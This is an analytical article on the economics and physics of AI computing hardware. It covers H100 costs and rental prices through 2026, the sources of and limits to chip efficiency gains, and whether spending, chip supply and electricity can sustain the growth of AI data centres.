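| Total | $1.47 | $2.34 |

These totals leave out staff and repairs, and are based on the chip running every hour of its life. If the chip lasted six years and its owner could sell only 80% of the hours, the owner would need to charge about $1.80 an hour to break even.

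Electricity is less than a tenth of the total cost. The chip's useful life matters much more, and nobody knows it in advance. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, financial analysts before late 2025 criticised cloud companies for assuming their chips would last six years. If it lasted only three years, an H100 bought at 2025 prices would have lost money at the rents of the time.

H100s have not become much cheaper to buy either. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single card at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, nearly four years after the chip's launch. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making them look expensive to buy, but its lowest figure is close to Epoch AI's 2025 price.

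### Rents fell for two years and then rose

Many developers rent their chips, often from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI hardware. The hourly rent covers everything in the table above plus the owner's profit, so it is a better guide to these developers' costs than the chip price is.

The price of compute is also hard to measure. Spheron found H100s for rent at prices from about $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. S&P Global Energy, which now publishes its own daily GPU rental prices, says rents depend on the chip, provider, type of service and contract structure. Most customers sign contracts for six months or longer and negotiate the price privately.

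SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also matches buyers and sellers of computing, publishes two kinds of H100 price. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the first, an index that combines prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces with surveys of contract prices, and gives extra weight to the largest clouds. The second comes from surveying more than 100 market participants about one-year contracts. The contract column below shows the middle half of those prices.

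| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contract, per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

Contract rents fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, so a dollar bought about 75% more time on the same chip. Rents then rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

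The composite index hardly moved over those months. SemiAnalysis explains that companies renting out chips by the hour seldom change their posted prices, so when demand rises, the number of available chips falls first. By February 2026 no on-demand H100s were left, and someone following posted prices could have missed the shortage until then.

Posted prices caught up later in the year. On 7 September, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The neocloud Nebius announced its second price rise in three months, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash, in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. On 1 October, its hourly price rose from $3.85 to $4.50 for an on-demand H100 and from $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300, another Blackwell chip, according to Asianet Newsable's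 *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, according to Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*.

These prices come from different sellers on different terms, so the gap between $3.28 and $5.97 doesn't measure how fast prices were rising. But each seller's price went up, and older chips became more expensive too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, B200 rents 120% and H200 rents 160%. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. Observer reports that Nvidia told investors some customers had renewed multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips at up to twice their original rate. Nvidia benefits when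 its old chips look valuable, but the independent price data also show older chips becoming more expensive to rent.

### Who benefited from the better chips?

Blackwell chips gave buyers much more performance per dollar, but renters got little of that benefit in 2026. On 7 September a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn, about 2.1 times the price of an H100. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second, so the same arithmetic was only about 10% cheaper on it. Some customers would still have preferred the B200 for its larger memory or its 4-bit mode, which this comparison ignores.

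Renters had done much better the previous autumn. The B200 entered the rental market in September 2025 at a higher price than the H200, but by November the gap had shrunk to 28 cents an hour because so many B200s had arrived at once, according to the investor Tunguz. In the second quarter of 2026 the gap was back up to $1.80. Owners can keep most of the gain from a more efficient chip until there are enough of them on the market for competition to pass it on to renters.

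### The memory shortage

Computing became more expensive to rent during the memory shortage, but memory was only part of the reason. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, to protect their margins. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new installations, which left fewer chips to rent.

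At the same time, demand was growing quickly, especially for AI agents and for generating images and video. AI developers also renewed their existing H100 rentals, which kept those chips off the market. An H100 installed in 2023 already had its memory, so the shortage didn't change the cost of supplying it. Its rent rose because customers wanted more computing and had fewer alternatives. The memory shortage helped limit those alternatives, but we can't separate its effect from that of demand with these data. In July, the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) described the best GPUs and high-bandwidth memory as sold out for the rest of 2026.

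The trend in purchase prices is less clear. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Servers became more expensive in early 2026, but Rubin may still offer more performance per dollar than Blackwell did. If so, buyers could get better value from new chips even though the rent on older chips rose.

B300 rents began to fall in October. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives figures from the startup Liquid Compute, which put a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, down 7% from $7.72 at the end of October but still 58% above the $4.55 it cost a year earlier. Liquid Compute's chief executive attributed the latest fall to new US restrictions on Chinese customers, which had left Asian data centres with chips they were trying to rent to Americans. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before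 the Dump*, describes a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by as much as 35%. These falls may be the start of a glut or a brief interruption in the rise.

### The price of a large training run

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be about twice the size of Grok 4's. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the run would take 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 700 million chip-hours. This would occupy 79,000 H100s for a year or about 290,000 for 100 days.

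| Date of one-year contract | Rent per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $1.6 billion |

A developer who waited five months to sign would have paid about $450 million more for the same computation. If computing prices had followed Epoch AI's 49% trend, the run would have become about 15% cheaper in that time. At Ornn's September price of $3.28, the run would have cost $2.3 billion, although renting that many chips at short-term prices would have driven the price up.

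The method of training can affect the price as much as the date does. If the developer could use 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the run would need about half the chip-hours, and the March price would fall to roughly $800 million. If utilisation were 30% instead of 40%, the 16-bit run would cost $2.2 billion.

Owning the chips would be cheaper per hour but require far more money upfront. At the $1.47 an hour calculated above, the run would cost about $1 billion. But to finish it in 100 days, the developer would first have to spend about $13 billion on hardware and $4 billion on buildings. It would also have to keep the chips busy for most of the next six years to bring the hourly cost down to $1.47.

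## What makes chips better now, and how much room is left?

Buyers got much more computing per dollar when they switched to Blackwell chips, but Rubin and its successors may not be able to repeat that gain. Smaller transistors now supply only a minor part of the improvement, and most of the rest came from changes in chip design that engineers can make only once.

### A thousandfold gain in ten years

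In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2023), compared the company's K20X GPU from 2012 with its H100 from a decade later. Peak speed on AI arithmetic rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second, doubling every year. He split the gain into four factors. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
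|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats (32 bits down to 8) | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5× | 37% |
| Better manufacturing (28 nanometres down to 5) | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× | 10% |
| All four multiplied together | 1,000× | 100% |

Manufacturing, the part of the improvement that Moore's law describes, would on its own have made chips less than 10% better each year. Its 2.5-fold gain is close to what we would expect after the end of Dennard scaling, since three generations of shrinking at a fixed voltage reduce the energy per operation about 2.9-fold.

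The four factors overlap, because the circuits for larger instructions need space that only smaller transistors could free. The list also omits electricity. An H100 has 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100 but draws 700 watts rather than 400, so its peak speed per watt is only 1.8 times as high.

### Matrix units

Specialised chips save energy by doing more arithmetic with each instruction. According to Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, fetching an instruction and its numbers uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), however much arithmetic the instruction does.

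| What one instruction does | Energy for the arithmetic | Arithmetic as a share of all energy |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 picojoules | 5% |
| Four 16-bit multiplications, added together | 6 picojoules | 17% |
| A small 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 picojoules | 79% |
| A small 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 picojoules | 84% |

Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, moved AI chips from the top of this table to the bottom. Peak speed rose almost sixfold between the P100 and the V100, the first Nvidia chip that had them. Once overhead takes only about a fifth of the energy, though, removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of less than 1.3, so no further change of this kind can bring another 12.5-fold gain.

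### Smaller numbers

In long multiplication, you multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. The same is true of a multiplier circuit. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, so a quarter of the bits takes about a sixteenth of the energy. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its length, which is one reason a chip usually gains about twofold, not fourfold, each time the number of bits halves.

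NVIDIA's Blackwell chips added a fast 4-bit mode. In the company's own tests, reported in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, training the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ran 1.9 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, and peak speed for running a finished model was three times as high. NVIDIA also found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, stayed about as accurate when converted to 4-bit after training, losing one point on each of two tests of knowledge and reasoning and gaining two on a mathematics test.

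The details of the format also matter. In one comparison that NVIDIA cites, a model trained in a rival 4-bit format, MXFP4, needed 36% more text to reach the same error. Training on that much more text would reduce a 1.9-fold speedup to 1.4-fold.

The industry has halved its number format three times, from 32 bits to 4, and could halve it at most twice more even if rounding never made models worse. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four, and a 1-bit number two. By Dally's calculation, the worst rounding error with 4 bits is 33% if the values are evenly spaced, and spacing them logarithmically reduces it to 9%. Designers also give each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 values cover the range the group needs.

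New number formats probably won't make chips much better. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for compressing models into fewer bits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that the best formats are already in the hardware. He thinks any new format would either save memory but slow down the arithmetic, or speed up the arithmetic but use more memory.

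### Skipping zeros

The H100 can skip half of its multiplications if two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. This doubles its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic from 2,000 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second. Dally's thousandfold gain includes this doubling, so the decade's gain was about 500-fold for a developer who trains an ordinary model without zeros in this pattern.

There is some room left here. Dally suggests research into patterns with more zeros, and into zeros in the intermediate results as well as in the parameters. If three of every four parameters could be zero and the model still worked, the arithmetic would speed up by another factor of two.

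### Denser transistors

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). That is about 98 million per square millimetre.

A 2021 essay on Moore's law and AI, posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that transistor density could still rise a long way. Density had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century with little deviation, despite repeated predictions that it would stop. The essay interpreted the semiconductor industry's roadmap as implying about a billion transistors per square millimetre by around 2028, which is ten times the H100's density.

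*The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a follow-up to the essay, reports that the roadmap's date for parallel wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres has slipped from 2028 to 2033. The follow-up attributes some of the delay to designers having other ways to save space. For example, they can move the wires that supply power to the back of the chip, which makes room on the front without shrinking anything.

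Newer plans also rely less on shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the forecasts of imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chip makers. Imec expects the spacing between transistor gates to stay at 42 nanometres from the generation called A10 to the one called A5, nominally 1 and 0.5 nanometres. These names no longer match the size of anything on the chip. The extra density is expected to come from stacking one transistor on top of another. According to Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, the first generation with a name below 1 nanometre is eight years away.

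Ho and colleagues quote an even more cautious forecast from the industry's 2022 roadmap, in which gate spacing falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. If every other dimension shrank in proportion, density would rise only 1.6-fold in 15 years.

### Have transistors stopped getting cheaper?

Chip makers produce chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and charge by the wafer. The cost of a transistor is therefore:

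cost per working transistor = wafer price / (transistors per wafer × share that work)

If a new process fits 1.6 times as many transistors on a wafer but the wafer costs twice as much, each transistor costs 25% more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, does not publish its wafer prices, so outsiders rely on estimates.

Asterisk bases its claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nanometres on a chart from the consultancy International Business Strategies. It adds that they have since risen to $2.16 at 3 nanometres, a level last seen around 2005. *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2025) agrees that costs are rising, because the cost per unit of wafer area is growing faster than density as manufacturing gets more complicated. But Hutcheson had defended Moore's law for over 40 years before he declared it dead in October 2025, 14 years after the date Asterisk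 gives. Both sources support the view that shrinking no longer makes transistors much cheaper. The evidence that this change came at 28 nanometres is much weaker, because it depends on one consultancy's estimates.

The date probably matters little for AI chips, because transistors make up a small part of their price. Asterisk doesn't specify how many transistors $2.16 buys. It can't be a million, because the transistors in one H100 would then cost $173,000, several times the price of the whole chip. The price is probably per billion transistors or per 100 million gates, a unit the industry also uses. The H100's transistors would cost about $170 in the first case and about $430 in the second, assuming four transistors per gate. Either is less than 2% of the chip's $26,000 price.

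### Memory and packaging

If Nvidia's average margin applies to the H100, each one costs the company roughly $6,500 to supply. The processor's transistors would account for only a few hundred dollars of that. Most of the rest must go to memory, testing, other parts and packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory together on a shared base.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Its many short connections carry far more data at once than the wires to an ordinary memory module. In 2023 Asterisk gave a price of $120 per gigabyte for the most advanced kind, against about $3 for ordinary memory. At that price, the 80 gigabytes in an H100 would have cost $9,600, more than Nvidia's estimated cost for the entire H100, so Nvidia probably paid much less. But even at a quarter of the price, the memory would have cost $2,400, several times as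 much as the transistors.

Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. From the second to the seventh generation of Google's TPU, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, from 46 trillion to 2,300 trillion operations a second. Memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold, from 600 to 7,370 gigabytes a second. To reach peak speed, the older chip had to do about 77 operations for every byte it read from memory, and the newer one has to do about 310.

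Delay is a separate problem. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPU memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, but the wait for the first byte has not improved. In one of the firm's calculations, a B200's memory is fast enough to support up to 3,047 tokens a second for a single user. Real systems are far slower, mainly because the GPU has to start, finish and coordinate a long series of small programs for every token.

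One forecast based on slow memory has already proved much too low. Asterisk noted in 2023 that the bandwidth of ordinary memory had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. It concluded that if this continued, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 without data movement taking too much time. Training compute has been growing about fivefold every year. AI chips use HBM, whose bandwidth has grown much faster than that of ordinary memory, and developers arrange the work so that the chip uses each number it fetches in many operations.

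### Joined dies and larger racks

Lithography machines can print only a limited area at once. The A100's die, or piece of silicon, measures 826 square millimetres and the H100's measures 814, both close to the maximum. For Blackwell, Nvidia put two dies into one package and sold them as a single chip. Its announced design for Rubin Ultra, a later version of Rubin, has four dies.

Joining dies makes a chip faster but does little to lower the cost of computing, because two dies need twice as much silicon and about twice as much electricity. The benefit is that data travels much faster between dies in the same package than between separate chips. The American company Cerebras has taken this furthest, selling a processor that covers 46,225 square millimetres, almost a whole wafer and 57 times the area of an H100.

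Nvidia has made a similar change to the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. A Blackwell rack connects 72 chips with the kind of fast links that usually connect only the eight chips in an H100 server, so developers can split a single matrix multiplication across more chips without waiting long for results. Dally says the switches between the chips can also sum gradients as they pass through, which doubles the effective bandwidth for that step.

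These gains partly explain why capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than arithmetic speed. Dettmers expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027 as racks approach the best possible layout, but he gives no calculation for the date. A manufacturer can always connect more chips, but the links, switches and cooling raise the price of each rack, and the delays between chips never fall to zero.

### The lowest possible energy per operation

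Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the factor ln 2.) An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

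Ordinary chips can't get close to the Landauer limit, and comparing the energy of different events inside them shows why. The first column comes from Ho and colleagues' figures.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one transistor, at best | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 10 to 350 |
| Charging one 240-nanometre wire at 0.7 volts | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8,000 |
| One 16-bit operation, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
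| Reading one bit from ordinary memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

A switch needs more energy than the Landauer limit because electrons would randomly cross a barrier only that high, and the transistor would lose its state. The wires are a bigger problem because a chip has to charge them to send any signal, and their capacitance per unit of length has hardly changed in 15 years. Shorter wires and a lower voltage would help, but transistors need roughly 0.2 volts or more to keep leakage under control.

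Ho and colleagues used these quantities to estimate the best efficiency conventional silicon chips could reach. They started from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, which needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. A real chip also needs circuits to control the work, so they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. They multiplied the number of switches by the energy each one uses, added the energy to charge the wires, and repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

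The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, this equals about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of an H100. If each 4-bit operation used only the energy of 30 switches at the Landauer limit, a joule would power about 2,500 times as many of them as the central estimate. Today's kind of chip will therefore stop improving long before it reaches that limit.

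Leading AI supercomputers have improved their performance per watt by 34% a year. At that pace, chips would use up the estimated 207-fold gain about 18 years after the H100's launch, around 2040. That estimate could be off by a factor of about five either way, so the date could fall between 2035 and 2046. If efficiency improved by only 10% a year, the rate Dally's breakdown gives for manufacturing gains alone, chips would take more than half a century to reach the limit. Engineers are therefore likely to run short of good ideas, or of money to build them, well before they reach the physical limit.

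The calculation counts only the short wires in and around the arithmetic circuits, so a real chip, which also has to reach memory, will do worse. The result also depends on the number format. An H100 is only twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while the square rule would make it four times as efficient. Measured in 8-bit operations, the remaining gain is about 410-fold.

Dally describes a small test chip that already achieves some of the remaining gain in energy efficiency. It does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, while an H100 does about 2.9 trillion 8-bit ones. It reached this figure at 0.46 volts, on data that was half zeros, and without the HBM and links that a full AI chip has to power. Low voltage also makes a chip slow. The test chip's clock ranged from 152 MHz to 1,760 MHz depending on the voltage, so getting the best efficiency would mean buying several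 times as much silicon for the same speed.

At present that would be a bad trade, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chips in the 10²⁷ FLOP training run priced in the previous section would use about $50 million of electricity, out of a total cost of more than a billion dollars. With chips 207 times as efficient, they would use about $240,000 worth. Energy efficiency sets a minimum cost for computing, but the price of hardware keeps the actual cost far above it.

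### Light, layers and new materials

Light already carries data between AI chips. Google has used optical links in its TPU systems for several generations, and Dally lists optical cables among the options for connecting racks of H100s. Computing with light is much further off. Asterisk describes an experimental optical switch from IBM that is 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary transistor, and another from the University of Arizona that is even faster. But the channel that guides the light can't be much narrower than the light's wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres. Transistors are far smaller, and no one has shown that a dense optical processor is possible.

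Stacked memory is mass-produced. HBM depends on stacking, and by 2021 makers of the flash memory in phones and laptops were selling chips with 144 layers. The results for processors are more modest. A two-layer processor released in 2021 raised transistor density by 40%, according to Asterisk. The main obstacle is heat, which is hard to remove from a layer in the middle of a stack of busy circuits. No existing processor is close to the one described in the LessWrong essay, which would have 100 layers of logic and 100 trillion transistors, over 1,000 times as many as the H100.

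Other materials have worked only on a tiny scale. Researchers at Tsinghua University reported a transistor with a gate 0.34 nanometres long, made of graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but an H100 chip needs 80 billion working transistors. Laboratories have also made memristors, components that store a value as electrical resistance, about 1 nanometre across. Imec's roadmap includes transistors made from sheets a few atoms thick, but Wccftech reports that the roadmap's furthest generation is dated 2046.

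Only reversible computing could get below the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy in each switch. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require completely redesigning the hardware. None of these technologies has results good enough to include in a forecast for the next ten years.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Dettmers makes the pessimists' strongest case. He writes that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that the improvements since have all been one-off features: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, HBM, faster ways of copying data within the chip, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He adds that as transistors shrink, moving data gets harder relative to doing arithmetic. Designers could easily fit far more arithmetic units on a chip, but memory could not supply them with data fast enough. In December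 2025 he thought that AI developers had one or two more years before further scaling became physically infeasible.

The price data contradict a literal reading of the claim about 2018. Performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, even on a measure that excludes gains from shorter number formats. The first year of evidence also goes against the forecast about scaling, since the capacity of the largest AI data centre more than tripled between December 2025 and November 2026.

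Dettmers's argument about one-off features is much better. Dally's figures support it, because number formats and matrix units provided more than three-quarters of the doublings in his breakdown, and neither can improve much further. But Dettmers can't show that no new feature will replace them. Engineers found six such features in about a decade, and someone who had made the same argument after the third would have been wrong.

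Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his post, leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips that run finished models often use less than 10%. He argued that better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused speed. He also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so the results of training on the newest clusters were not yet known. He and Dettmers continued the argument on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused.

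Both can be right, because Fu is mostly describing better use of existing chips, while Dettmers is describing the chips themselves. Fu's gains are also limited. A developer who raises utilisation from 20% to 60% gets three times as much from the same hardware, but further improvement can add at most two-thirds more. The very low utilisation figures for running models are also harder to improve than they look, because memory, not arithmetic, usually limits the speed.

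Rubin should provide a cleaner test than earlier generations did, because there is little left to gain from using numbers with fewer bits. Engineers will have found a new way to improve chips if Rubin offers much more 4-bit performance per dollar and per watt than Blackwell. If most of its advantage comes from putting more silicon and power in each rack, Dettmers will have been right about the hardware, though he made his claim too early.

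### A bet on operations per joule

In 2021, a commenter on the LessWrong essay gave a 65% chance that GPUs and similar chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would do a hundred times as many. He expected a factor of two from manufacturing and a factor of five from better low-precision matrix units. The essay's author was more pessimistic, arguing that even transistor density would not grow tenfold by then and that energy efficiency improves more slowly than density.

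When the prediction was made, the best chip, the A100, did 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and the H100 does 1.4 trillion. If efficiency grew 34% a year, as it has in leading AI supercomputers, it would have risen a little over fourfold in the five years since the prediction and would reach tenfold in late 2029. The largest sites have improved faster since mid-2024, by a little over 40% a year. At that rate from the start, efficiency would reach tenfold in 2028.

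If the smaller formats count, the prediction has probably come true already. A developer who did 16-bit work in 2021 and can now use 4-bit numbers gains roughly another factor of four, for a total of about 17. But the A100 could already multiply 4-bit whole numbers, at about 3.1 trillion operations per joule, so part of this gain comes from better ways of using short numbers rather than more efficient circuits. A hundredfold improvement by 2028 looks out of reach with or without the smaller formats.

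## Can money, factories and electricity sustain the growth?

If each new generation of chips brings a smaller improvement, a company that wants much more computing has to buy more chips and find buildings and electricity for them. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues calculated what the leading AI supercomputer would need if the growth they had measured since 2019 continued.

| | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
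|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 3 million | 20 million |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 0.6 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |

The building would cost about another $90 billion in 2030, which brings the total to $290 billion. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably get the chips and the money. They expected electricity to be the main constraint, because 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, and they knew of no industrial site that used even several gigawatts.

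The largest sites are ahead of this schedule so far. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, had about twice the capacity the trend gives for that month. Growing from there to 20 million by June 2030 would require an increase of about 2.1-fold a year, less than the past rate of 2.5-fold. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, when the trend gives about 2.2 million.

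The $200 billion figure is less certain. It works out to $10,000 of hardware per H100-equivalent, compared with about $35,000 per H100-equivalent for Colossus in early 2025. Reaching that price would require performance per dollar to keep rising at close to its past rate of 32% a year. The same capacity would cost about $90 billion if performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, as it did for chip buyers between 2023 and 2025. It would cost more than $400 billion if the only gains were the 10% a year from better manufacturing.

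### Who is paying?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the construction, partly for their own use and partly to rent capacity to AI developers. Together they spent over $210 billion on servers, buildings and other long-lasting assets (capital expenditure) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars in 2027 is likely, since the companies have told investors to expect large increases. Bank of America estimates as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, though its estimate may cover more companies. The 2025 figure below is the 2024 total increased by 70%, the growth rate that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives for 2025.

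| Year | Capital expenditure of the four companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | Fitzgerald's figures |
| 2025 | about $425 billion | 70% growth on 2024 |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | Companies' own plans |
| 2027 | $1,000–1,163 billion | Fitzgerald; Bank of America |

On these figures, spending growth slows from about 70% a year to between 37% and 59% in 2027. The hardware cost of the leading machine has been rising by about 90% a year. If that continued, the machine would take an ever larger share of total spending. Some of that spending is also unrelated to AI. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, made up only about two-thirds of the company's spending in the third quarter.

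One company could still afford the 2030 machine. It would cost $290 billion over two or three years of construction, less than Amazon would spend in that time at its 2026 rate of $220 billion a year. SpaceX may spend nearly as much as the machine's full price in 2027, three years earlier. According to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, the company plans to invest $278 billion that year to develop its Colossus data centres. That is more than three times the $88.1 billion it planned for 2026, so there is some reason to doubt that SpaceX will spend that much.

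Until recently, the big four paid for construction out of their profits and had plenty left. Fitzgerald reports that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell by 70% to $62 billion over the year to September 2026. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. The companies are borrowing to fill the gap, and together with Oracle they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies that the builders will spend about $163 billion more than they take in.

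Investors have started to object. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after reporting that its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Slower growth in Google's search business was part of the reason. Microsoft's shares rose after it reported 48% growth in its cloud service and positive cash flow.

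### How much revenue does the spending need?

Google says that about 65% of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networks, which usually last six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the same split applies to all $730 billion of 2026 spending, and the buildings last 20 years on average, the servers, networks and buildings will lose about $92 billion of their value every year. Investors who want a 10% return need another $73 billion in the first year. The 2026 spending therefore has to earn about $165 billion in its first year, before electricity and staff costs, and 2027's spending will have to earn another $225–265 billion.

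AWS's revenue lags behind its capital spending. It spent $51.1 billion on capital in the third quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and took in $46 billion of revenue, up 39%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would be extraordinary for a business of this size, but it couldn't support capital spending that doubles every year for long.

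AI developers' revenue has grown much faster, from a smaller base. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic spent all of that on computing, it would cover about a quarter of the $165 billion. A few more years of growth even half as fast would justify the construction, but if developers' revenue grew by only 50% in a year, the builders would be left with a lot of equipment that doesn't pay for itself.

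The size of the economy sets a looser limit. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output and equal to 3% of US output. If it kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would pass 5% of world output in a little over three years, 10% in just under five, and 100% within ten. Spending growth would have to slow by the early 2030s, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

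### Chips, packaging and memory

Two million chips would be a small part of world production in 2030. Pilz and colleagues projected that factories would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips that year, so the leading machine would need between 1% and 27% of them. Recent sales support the high end of the production projection. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and then stayed flat, a machine with 20 million H100-equivalents in June 2030 would hold about an eighth of all the AI computing ever sold. Someone could build it, but it would leave noticeably fewer chips for other buyers.

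Chip supply matters more for the industry as a whole. An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, each from a different kind of factory, and the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be finished.

In 2025 memory and packaging were scarcer than processors. TSMC's most advanced production lines also make chips for phones and computers, and a commenter on an essay by the AI forecaster Vladimir Nesov estimated that AI chips took up only 5–10% of their capacity. TSMC could therefore make more AI processors by converting lines used for other products. Few other products need HBM or the kind of packaging that AI chips use, so manufacturers had little spare capacity to convert and had to build more. The commenter thought AI was using up TSMC's spare lines as fast as packaging and memory allowed.

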